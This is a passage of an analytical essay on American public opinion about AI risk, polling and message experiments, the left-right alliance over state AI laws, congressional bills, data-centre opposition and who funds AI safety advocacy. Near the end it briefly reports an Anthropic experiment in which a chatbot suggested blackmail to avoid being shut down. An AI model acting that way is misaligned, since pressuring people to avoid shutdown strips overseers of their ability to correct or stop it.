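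- September: √((0.47 + 0.48 − 0.01²) ÷ 400) = 4.87 points
- October: √((0.54 + 0.39 − 0.15²) ÷ 400) = 4.76 points

Combining them gives √(4.87² + 4.76²) = 6.81 points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of error of about 13 points on the change, which is smaller than the 16-point rise. But this calculation treats each poll as a simple random sample, as does Navigator's published margin of 3.1 points for December. If weighting increased the error as much as it did in AP-NORC's September poll, the margin would be about 18 points, and chance alone could explain the rise.

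A single odd sample in September would also explain both the fall and the recovery, since Republicans' views in December and October were nearly the same. The older men are another reason for caution, because they swung by 22 points, more than Republicans did, even though many of them must be Democrats or independents. Navigator picked these two groups from a larger set, and chance tends to exaggerate the real change in whichever groups move most in a poll.

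The September fall was probably partly real, since it appeared among both Republicans and non-Republicans. Trump may well have contributed to the recovery among Republicans, but three polls of different people are not enough to establish that.

It is also unclear how much the recovery had to do with worry. In the same week as Navigator's October poll, most Republicans still told the Economist's pollster that AI was advancing too quickly. If Trump's cue made Republicans like AI more, it did not persuade most of them that the pace was fine. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports that a Reuters/Ipsos poll published on 7 October found most voters wanted new rules and thought the administration was taking the risks too lightly.

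### Do people listen to the lab leaders?

Most Americans do not know who Amodei is, although critics who say the frontier labs manufacture fear often have him in mind. In Navigator's October poll, 83% were unfamiliar with him, less than a month after his call for a slowdown made national news. Another 12% viewed him unfavourably and 6% favourably. Altman was better known, but 65% were still unfamiliar with him, while 22% viewed him unfavourably and 13% favourably.

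So Amodei and Altman can't have much personal authority with the public. Someone who has never heard of Amodei cannot be worried about AI because they trust him, and most people who have heard of him don't like him. Party cues work because voters feel loyal to the leader, and neither man has that kind of following.

Low name recognition doesn't rule out influence by other routes. A headline such as "AI chief warns of disaster" can frighten readers who don't remember the name. Politicians, journalists and paid influencers can repeat a warning without saying where it came from. Elon Musk is also an exception to the low recognition. He runs an AI company and has warned about the technology for years, and 92% of Navigator's respondents had an opinion of him. The public viewed him unfavourably by a net 20 points, but Republicans viewed him favourably by a net 31. That makes him the lab leader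 most likely to prompt Republicans to worry about AI, if any could.

### What happens when people read warnings

Experiments avoid some of these difficulties because researchers randomly assign what each participant reads. They can show whether a warning can change opinion, but not how much real warnings have changed it.

The largest test of extinction warnings is in Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite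 real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

The existential headlines modestly raised fears of catastrophe. On a five-point scale of how capable AI was of causing such disasters, they raised the average by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the increase was 0.31 points, no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

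Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and they found no consistent evidence that it does. In the first experiment, people who read about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm too, by 0.18 points out of five. The only result that suggested distraction came from the second experiment, where existential headlines lowered the expected impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of ten. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correction, and the larger third experiment found a small, insignificant change in the other direction.

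People in every group, including those who read no headlines, thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that company warnings about extinction are the main source of public worry. But reading five headlines in one sitting is a poor approximation of three years of news. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the result concerns individuals and does not show whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention. A senator with time for only one hearing on AI has to choose a subject, even if the public worries about many harms at once.

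Campaigners are more interested in which warnings make people act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each respondent saw 15 random sets of four messages and had to pick the most and least compelling in each set, which leaves little room for agreement bias.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came third and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Because the method only compares messages with each other, it cannot show that any of them would lead people to act.

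Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, tried to measure action more directly. In a trial reported in March 2026, it randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. Human extinction again came last, scoring 14 on an index where environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58 and harm to relationships 38. These scores are relative, not percentages of readers who would act. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, though signing takes little effort.

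Accounts of Social Change Lab's research differ on what alarmed people most. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) also ranked AI warfare as the top concern, and concluded that it was the issue most likely to prompt protest. These accounts are compatible with the index if the harm that frightens people most is not the one they feel most able to act on. In that case, the Network was wrong to infer that the issue people worry about most is also the one most likely to make them protest.

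The same difference appears with jobs. Americans found messages about jobs the most compelling, while in Britain jobs came well behind the environment as a reason to act. The countries and methods differ, but focus groups run by Trippenbach and colleagues may help explain the difference. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

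Messages about extinction may persuade poorly partly because campaigners usually describe it in the abstract. In an experiment with several stories about AI risks, *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* found that the most compelling one was about an identifiable victim killed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was the only invented story about the future, and it was more compelling than real ones from news reports. A skilled campaigner could presumably raise more concern about catastrophe than the standard messages do.

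The organisations behind these tests wanted to mobilise people, so they had no reason to make extinction look like a weak message. In its funding appeal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab assumed that most people were already concerned and asked for money to study how to turn that concern into participation. It was trying to use public worry for a campaign, and it admitted it had had little success so far.

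If the labs wanted to stir up the public, extinction was a poor choice of subject, though it may have been a better one for reaching politicians. The campaign group ControlAI used warnings of catastrophe to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from different parties to support it publicly. A company that wanted a particular law could gain from persuading politicians this way without frightening voters.

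### Jobs, incidents and data centres

Causes other than campaigns explain much of the worry. In June 2025, Seismic Foundation, the organisation behind Trippenbach's research, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. It found that 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Concern was higher among women and people on lower incomes. That is roughly what one would expect if people were judging how AI might affect their own lives, since people with less money have less to fall back on if they lose a job.

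Incidents seem to affect public interest more than open letters do. Trippenbach and colleagues found that hardly anyone searched online for "AI extinction", even after the 2023 pause letter and the statement on extinction. Searches for "AI regulation" also stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported that Adam Raine's parents blamed ChatGPT for the teenager's suicide. The family's lawsuit named OpenAI as the defendant, so it's hard to see it as a company's publicity campaign. However, searches measure curiosity rather than worry, and a parent who looked up the story may have been worried for months. In June, before those reports, 69% of parents in Seismic's survey were worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI.

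Social Change Lab noticed a similar effect during its British trial, which overlapped with the scandal over sexualised images of real people produced by Grok, the chatbot from Musk's xAI. In the week the scandal peaked, many more participants brought up child safety in their own words, as Zaller's model would predict.

Personal use is harder to interpret. Russell and colleagues found in December 2025 that people who used AI daily or weekly viewed it far more favourably than others did. Using AI might reassure people, or people who like it might use it more. Growing use did not make the country as a whole fonder of AI. Between December 2025 and October 2026, weekly use rose 7 points to 56%, while the share of Americans with a favourable view fell from 49% to 46%. At work, using AI may make people more wary of it. The Contentious Politics of AI Network cites surveys of more than 1,000 employees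 in which the heaviest users were more anxious about AI and more inclined to resist it.

Opinion on data centres changed much faster. In December 2025, 36% of voters supported building one in their community, 32% opposed it and 32% were unsure. Most had heard little or nothing about the subject. By May 2026, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed data centres near them. The questions were not worded identically, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Trump was promoting construction during those months, so Republicans who turned against data centres were not following him.

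Other politicians did give voters cues. The Contentious Politics of AI Network reported in early 2026 that Democrats were increasingly presenting themselves as the party against data centres, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had also strongly opposed AI. But Russell and colleagues report that voters in both parties were already most concerned about higher electricity bills before most of them had heard much from any politician. Voters also seemed to want cheaper power more than a ban. They preferred a message about making technology companies pay their fair share to the case for more building by 44 points, but preferred a message about slowing or stopping construction to that same case by only 4.

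### How to find out who moved first

Panel data could settle much of the argument. Researchers would need to interview the same people before and after a leader took a position, and compare people who had started out equally worried. For Trump's statements in September 2026, they could estimate two equations:

worry in October = a + b × worry in June + c × approval of Trump in June

approval of Trump in October = d + e × approval of Trump in June + f × worry in June

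If voters followed Trump's lead on AI, then among people who were equally worried in June, those who approved of him at the time would be less worried by October than those who did not, and c would be negative. If worry about AI was changing people's politics, those who were most worried in June would approve of Trump less by October, and f would be negative. Both could be true at once. Researchers would also have to ask what news people followed, because Trump's supporters might have become calmer after watching a channel that played down the danger, regardless of what Trump had said.

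The interviews should ask about specific worries separately, because Trump might be able to reassure Republicans about losing control of AI but not about their electricity bills, and a single question about general worry would not show the difference. They should also record whether people had heard the statements of Trump, Amodei and others. If worry fell just as much among Trump supporters who had not heard his statements as among those who had, the statements were probably not the cause.

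Pew may already have some of the necessary data, since many of the same panel members may have answered its questions in both June and October 2026. Many may also have answered in both December 2022 and summer 2023, before and after the jump in concern. Comparing each person's answers across those surveys could show whether the newly worried were mainly people who had heard a lot about AI, people who had tried ChatGPT, or people who had done neither. If most had tried ChatGPT, the open letters would look much less important.

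## Testing whether the left-right alliance is a movement

Voters in both parties worry about AI, and parts of the left and right have worked together on the issue several times since 2025. Their biggest victory came in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 against a ban on state AI laws.

### The 2025 fight over state laws

House Republicans had put the ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the One Big Beautiful Bill, that year's main budget legislation. A budget bill of this kind needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so Republicans could have passed it without any Democratic votes. Woolf writes in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that most of the opposition began only after the House had passed the bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, had voted for the bill and said afterwards that she had not known the moratorium was in it.

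The moratorium's opponents had little else in common. Bernie Sanders, the Massachusetts Democrat Ed Markey and union leaders opposed it from the left, and Greene, Bannon, religious conservatives and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, opposed it from the right. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, joined 16 other Republican governors in writing to congressional leaders that they supported Trump's vision of American dominance in AI, but not a provision that took away states' power to protect their citizens. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, feared that the moratorium would undo a child-protection law that Texas had just passed, and the state's legislature would not meet again for two years.

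Ted Cruz of Texas, who strongly backed the moratorium, tried to save it by negotiating with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a fellow Republican. They agreed to shorten it to five years and add some exemptions. Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office, and the deal collapsed. Blackburn then joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, in proposing an amendment to remove the moratorium, and the Senate passed the amendment.

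The 99 votes exaggerate how many senators opposed the moratorium. Only one voted to keep it, so nearly all its supporters must have given up once it was going to lose. Republicans held 53 seats and removing the moratorium took 51 votes, so if the whole Democratic side voted to remove it, only four Republicans were needed. Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had already rebelled, and Blackburn was the fourth.

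The vote also doesn't measure how much senators worried about AI. Greene called the moratorium a violation of states' rights, but a conservative could object on those grounds to a federal ban on state laws about almost anything. Paxton opposed the moratorium too, though he wanted Texas to regulate AI lightly. The opponents only had to agree that states should be free to decide for themselves how to regulate AI.

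Still, they beat a well-funded industry. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which lobbies on AI, told Woolf it was the technology industry's first such defeat in recent memory. Beall was on the winning side and had reason to play up the victory, but a party with a majority rarely abandons part of its own president's main bill.

### Later attempts to override the states

Trump and his allies kept trying to override state AI laws. By November 2025, Republicans in Congress were circulating new language to do so (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December, Trump bypassed Congress with the order to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

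The White House followed this in March 2026 with a framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures was a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, responded to each that only Congress could do what the administration wanted.

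Trump's attempt to block state AI regulations did not deter most states. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that state legislators introduced more AI bills in the first half of 2026 than in the year before, and that some of the sponsors were Republicans. Illinois legislators voted almost unanimously to make developers of large models hire independent auditors to check whether the companies follow their own safety policies.

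Colorado, however, replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one that relies on notices to the public. It did so after Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department challenged the original law in court, but before any judge ruled. The timing does not prove that the lawsuits caused the change, but opponents of state regulation got part of what they wanted without winning a vote in Congress.

### Two joint statements

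In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be safe and the public strongly supported building it. The signers included Hinton, Bengio, Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry.

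A longer declaration followed in March 2026, with 34 principles under five themes: human control, concentration of power, human experience, liberty and corporate accountability. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) lists Bannon and Beck among the signatories, along with the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Public Citizen and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The signatories wanted labels on AI-generated content, a ban on legal personhood for AI systems and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm.

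These demands are specific, so the declaration is better evidence of agreement than a general expression of worry would be. But with 34 principles to choose from, groups can sign for different reasons. A teachers' union can sign to protect children and an actors' union to protect its members' work, and neither has to say which principles it would give up to get a law passed.

The Future of Life Institute also helped coordinate the declaration, and it later organised the Washington event where Sanders and Bannon spoke. If one organisation keeps bringing the partners together, the alliance may depend on it. The moratorium fight is better evidence of independent concern, because the governors and senators who opposed it had their own responsibilities to defend and came together around a vote in Congress rather than a document an advocacy group had drafted.

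### Why each group joined

The journalist Brian Merchant, who writes about workers and technology, told Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* that many in the labour movement see AI mostly as the latest form of automation and workplace surveillance. Unions' clearest successes came through contracts. After the strikes of 2023, Hollywood actors won control over digital replicas of themselves, and studios agreed not to replace writers with generative AI. Merchant doubted that the head of the AFL-CIO could say clearly what AI policy the federation wanted.

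Some religious conservatives object to building a mind greater than a human one. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, told Woolf that this was among "the most blasphemous endeavors". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, attributed much of the right's unease to the belief that God gave humans a special place that nothing else should take. But a group of Christian ministers wrote to the White House in May 2025 that they wanted AI to accelerate, though responsibly.

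Harm to children persuades people who don't object to technology in general. Paxton, a former teacher and school counsellor, did not want companies to "beta-test on our kids". Hawley, who had ranked job losses as the top risk in February 2026, later called child safety the most immediate concern.

Sanders and Bannon both distrust the companies. Curi reported that Bannon said at the September 2026 event that Americans would not be "supplicants to the oligarchs". Someone who distrusts the companies can oppose them without believing their warnings. The investor Roger McNamee, for example, told Woolf that the companies' talk of doom was a way to raise money. So the alliance includes people who accept one of the main charges against it.

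Others joined because they think AI could kill everyone. The speed of AI progress is their main reason to act, while many on the left think companies exaggerate it. Merchant said that Sanders's remarks about existential risk had been "alienating" to some on the labour left.

### Where they disagree about remedies

The sharpest disagreement is over China. Sanders wants a treaty in which the United States and China both pause advanced AI. Bannon wants to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to rules at home. Both could support a pause in the United States, but Sanders's treaty requires the cooperation of a government that Bannon's policy would antagonize.

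The demands are partly compatible, though. In December 2026 Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, called for a pause on both advanced AI development and chip sales to China (Popli 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). Her proposal combines Sanders's demand at home with part of Bannon's demand abroad.

The partners also disagree about how far to restrict AI. When Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed banning superintelligence in September, Steinhauser praised them for taking the danger seriously. But Steinhauser wanted "a more measured approach" and did not endorse the ban, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

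The alliance's members agree more on a less ambitious programme. By mid-September 2026, safety, consumer and conservative family groups were jointly asking the Senate to require binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits, and to preserve states' right to go further. These demands are narrower than a ban but exceed what most companies had accepted, and they are specific enough for legislators to vote on.

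### Opposition to data centres

Ordinary people have organised against AI mostly at planning meetings. In September 2025, hundreds came to a planning commission meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, a community of about 8,000, to oppose a billion-dollar data centre. The commission's meetings usually drew about three members of the public. At this one, more than a hundred people spoke, and it ran past two in the morning. The township imposed a six-month halt in November, and the developer later withdrew.

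Local opponents have succeeded elsewhere too. Understanding AI cites an analysis by the news site Heatmap, which found that developers cancelled more than 25 data centre projects in 2025 after local opposition. Those projects represented over $50 billion in spending. Developers eventually cancelled 40% of the projects that met local opposition, though some may have failed for other reasons too.

Opposition to data centres does not necessarily carry over to wider AI policy. Nearly two-thirds of the speakers in Howell mentioned water. Understanding AI describes that problem as greatly exaggerated, because data centres use little water compared with farms and factories. Other speakers wanted to keep the area rural. Those residents get what they want once the developer leaves, even if it builds elsewhere. After withdrawing a project in Matthews, North Carolina, one developer proposed a similar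 one about a hundred miles away. Factories that make servers and electrical equipment for data centres have met almost no opposition, which suggests that most protesters object to the data centres themselves rather than to the industry.

There are some signs of a wider aim. Some local activists mention the long-term direction of AI, and by March 2026 legislators in 12 states had proposed temporary bans on new data centres. That month, Sanders tried to connect local anger to national policy. He and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, proposed halting all data-centre construction until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law. This would give residents the halt they wanted and the rest of the alliance leverage over national AI policy.

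The idea attracted Bannon but hardly anyone in Congress. The Jerusalem Post (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that months later no other senator had co-sponsored it and 14 Democrats supported the House version. Most Americans by then opposed a data centre near them, so national politicians apparently did not see opposition to a nearby data centre as a demand for a national ban.

### Protests and persistence

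Campaigners against dangerous AI have drawn much smaller crowds. On 21 March 2026, about 200 people marched in San Francisco to ask the labs to agree to a pause. This was the largest AI safety protest in American history; earlier ones had drawn about 25 people. Even if only 200 people attended the meeting in Howell, they made up 2.5% of the township's population. The same share of San Francisco's population would be about 20,000 people.

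The organiser, Michaël Trazzi, said that he wanted to persuade Anthropic's employees rather than attract the biggest possible crowd, so he chose a demand that he thought they could support. In September 2025 Trazzi and another protester had gone on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office for two and a half weeks. Four months later a journalist asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company joined in, and he answered "I think so". Such protests can influence a lab without showing that they have wide public support.

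The 2023 pause letter drew more than 30,000 signatures, but organised membership is a better measure of a movement. Pause AI, a campaign group founded that year, has volunteer chapters in several countries, but the turnout in San Francisco suggests that few Americans were active in the cause. The data centre campaigns, by contrast, have many local groups but no shared national demand.

The partners can also be uneasy with each other. Pause AI organised a march in Britain in February 2026 with Pull the Plug, a left-leaning group. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears human extinction from AI, complained afterwards that most of the speeches were generally hostile to big technology companies, a position he did not want to support. In American primaries, AI safety donors and Sanders's allies have sometimes backed rival Democrats.

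The alliance does better on persistence, which Tilly also required. Bannon fought the moratorium in June 2025, signed both joint statements, backed the ban on data centres and spoke in Washington in September 2026. Sanders and Hawley were still pressing for restrictions more than a year after the moratorium vote. These three were not reacting to a single news story, though politicians and broadcasters find it easier to persist than volunteers do because campaigning is their job.

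By Tilly's definition, local opposition to data centres is clearly a movement, or a collection of small ones. The campaign to prevent catastrophe uses the methods of a movement but does not yet have the numbers. The national left-right alliance is mostly a coalition of leaders and organisations. Several of these organisations, such as the unions, have many members, but those members joined for other reasons.

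### Why blocking is easier than enacting

In 2025, four Republican senators were enough to stop the moratorium, but passing an AI law would usually require 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. The main proposals before Congress in 2026 show how much progress the alliance had made.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre moratorium | Sanders (independent), Ocasio-Cortez (Democrat) | Halt construction until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law | No Senate co-sponsors |
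| Superintelligence ban | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence, and pause advanced AI until a new federal department writes safety rules | Introduced in September with little chance of passing |
| Senate safety bill | Thune and Cruz (Republicans), Klobuchar (Democrat) | Make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them | Talks stalled in September |
| AI evaluation bill | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI, including for loss of control | Sponsors pressed for a vote in September |
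| "Kill switch" bill | Moran (Republican), Lieu (Democrat) | Require an off switch, and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns | No floor vote by mid-September |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Make large developers publish safety plans, and override some state laws | Trahan proposed a rewrite in November |

The two proposals that would halt something came only from the left. All four proposals with sponsors from both parties would let companies keep building while they tested, disclosed or prepared for danger. Legislators in both parties could agree on regulating AI, but only through measures well short of what Sanders wanted.

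Sanders and Casar went furthest, proposing a ban on artificial superintelligence that would punish violators with up to 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself. Their support is hard to explain as a corporate strategy, because the law would stop their own companies' most ambitious work.

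The Senate safety bill looked the most likely to pass because John Thune, the Republican majority leader, helped write it. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was reportedly the main motivation for the bill (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, 2026). Senators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

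By 29 September the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the Democratic negotiator, had confirmed that no committee would act before the election. Trump opposed regulation, but its supporters were also divided. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the talks, while Anthropic, many Democrats and safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself. Cantwell, who had helped defeat the moratorium, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak.

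The 2025 victory therefore makes a federal law harder to write. Companies and many Republicans want one national rule in exchange for accepting regulation, but the alliance first united to protect state laws. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the FRONTIER Act that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. It drew severe criticism from both parties. In November, Trahan proposed keeping state laws that are stricter than the federal one. With that concession to the alliance, the bill could lose the support of Republicans who want a single standard.

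After the election, legislators put more effort into building institutions than into choosing a rule. On 19 November two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Nathaniel Moran, launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Seven of its 26 founders were Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). The Republicans were defying a president of their own party, but the whole caucus was only 6% of the House.

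Slotkin (2026) proposed a joint House and Senate committee on AI with "full power to pass laws and conduct oversight", modelled on the committee that oversaw nuclear energy from 1946. A permanent committee would give both parties a reason to keep working on AI after news coverage fades. But Slotkin also blamed Republicans for doing "absolutely nothing" when they had the chance, which will not help recruit them.

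Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, so they can decide which bills get a vote, but they will still need Republican support. With 51 senators, for example, they would need nine Republicans to reach 60 votes and 16 to reach the 67 needed to override a veto. In *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*, Thune told Kight (2026) that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails. If Thune was right, persuading Trump may be easier than finding 16 Republicans to defy him.

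### AI in the 2026 midterms

After the midterms, Sanders said that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country" (Newsweek, *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 2026). *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) concluded that AI was rarely the headline issue. Both can be right, because candidates in many places talked about AI without making it the centre of their campaigns.

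They talked mostly about data centres. The Jerusalem Post reported before the election that advertisements criticising data centres had appeared in more than 70 House and Senate races. That was about one in seven of the seats contested. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both promoted data centres for their economic benefits, then moved to pause or restrict some. Politicians who change position shortly before an election usually think voters care about the issue.

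Loss of control featured in at least one important race. Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan and an ally of Trump, said that Amodei's September warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development", Basu reported. Michigan was closely divided and anger over data centres was strong there, so Rogers may have been following voters as well as Amodei. Either way, he thought a Republican could safely disagree with Trump on AI.

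The result was not a referendum on AI. Democrats won both chambers, but AI had been a low priority for voters in September.

### Whether the alliance will last

Sceptics think the left and right share an opponent for now but have different goals. Understanding AI argued in the spring of 2026 that the groups disagree about what the threat is and what to do about it, and that the industry would probably keep growing despite them. On this view, the alliance shrinks each time one group gets what it wants. Residents stop campaigning when a developer withdraws, actors when they get a good contract, and parents perhaps when Congress passes a law on chatbots. The people who fear extinction would then have the fewest supporters and the demand that is hardest to meet.

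Partisanship could also divide the alliance. Some Republicans will find it harder to support AI regulation once Democrats run Congress and can take the credit. Opponents of regulation have already tried to make the alliance look disloyal. Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist and Trump donor, called it the "BBC", for Bernie, Bannon and the Chinese Communist Party. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman from Kentucky, doubted that Congress would act, because AI companies fund politicians and help write the rules.

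The best reply is that coalitions do not need a common motive to pass laws. The Illinois legislators who voted for audits need not have agreed about God, jobs or extinction. Their near-unanimous vote also shows that the two parties can enact rules for the most advanced AI, at least at the state level, where a president cannot veto them. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) points out that members of both parties in Congress have often cooperated after a crisis. They passed large infrastructure and semiconductor laws after the pandemic, and a gun safety law in 2022. Another incident like the Hugging Face breach could lead them to cooperate on AI.

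The sceptics are probably right about the most ambitious proposals. No Republican in Congress had backed Sanders's proposed ban on data centres, and his proposed ban on superintelligence went too far even for some safety campaigners. The sceptics' case is weaker on audits and testing, because those bills have sponsors in both parties and would not require the two sides to settle their disagreement over China. If Hawley, Moran and other Republicans keep supporting them after Democrats take over in January, it will be much harder to argue that the alliance is temporary.

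## Tracing the money on each side

Each side accuses the other of buying support. Sacks has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' poor opinion of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reported that Public First Action, a group that campaigns for stricter rules, described 2026 as an election that "anti-regulatory voices are trying to buy".

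Disclosure law makes parts of both charges easy to check. Super PACs must name their donors and companies must report what they spend on federal lobbying, but many nonprofits can keep their donors secret. Funders on both sides can be compared by how much they gave, what the money was for, and whether they would gain financially from the policy they want.

### Philanthropists and congressional fellows

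For most of the past decade, the donors behind AI safety work tried to persuade experts and officials, not the public. The Inquirer reported that they spent hundreds of millions of dollars on nonprofits and grants, and people they supported found work in AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Open Philanthropy, the largest of these funders, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025.

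In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies, through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Keegan McBride, an Oxford lecturer, cited the story's headline in his National Interest article *The Threat of “AI Safety” to American AI Leadership*. He argued that a "small, influential, and well-financed lobbying effort" had shaped Biden's executive order on AI and the government's new AI safety institute.

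The fellowships are good evidence that donors bought access, but not that they created public concern. A fellow who briefs a senator can affect which risks a bill covers without the senator's constituents ever hearing about it. Outside groups have also long funded congressional staff, and scientific societies have paid for fellows since the 1970s.

The Future of Life Institute has a different source of money. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the institute tokens worth about $665 million on paper. A gift that large lets it keep campaigning even if every other donor stops giving.

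Moskovitz and Tallinn have a clearer conflict of interest, because both invested early in Anthropic. When the Inquirer asked for comment, Coefficient Giving declined and Tallinn did not respond. But it isn't obvious which way the conflict would push them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who criticises its safety practices, told the newspaper that many safety advocates risked being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt those companies. A self-interested shareholder in Anthropic might want the public worried enough to support audits but not to stop the company's work. Some safety groups want an immediate halt to all work on superintelligence, which would cost Anthropic's shareholders a great deal.

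### Paying people to post

By April 2026 safety groups were also trying to reach the public directly by paying people who already had an online audience. ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, the Inquirer reported. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of SciShow, a popular science programme run by Hank Green, and that episode drew 1.8 million views.

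The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 such projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. Another programme, the Frame Fellowship, supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks and required 60% of their posts in that time to deal with AI's effects on society. Fellows could choose which effects to cover, and one posted mainly about work and jobs.

These payments buy attention more reliably than agreement. After making the sponsored episode, Green told the newspaper that he still leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". Creators also have their own reasons to exaggerate. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. When the video flopped, Spartz changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's research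 paper, and it reached 10 million views.

### Anthropic's $40 million

Anthropic (2026) announced in February that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, and it gave another $20 million in July. This is the clearest case of a frontier lab funding the campaign for stricter rules. In the February announcement, Anthropic listed the policies it wanted to promote: transparency about the most powerful models, a federal framework that would override state laws only if it was stronger than they were, export controls on AI chips, and rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks.

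Anthropic denied that these policies were for its own benefit, saying they would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself and spare smaller developers. The export controls are harder to reconcile with that denial, because they would weaken Chinese labs that compete with Anthropic, whatever their effect on national security.

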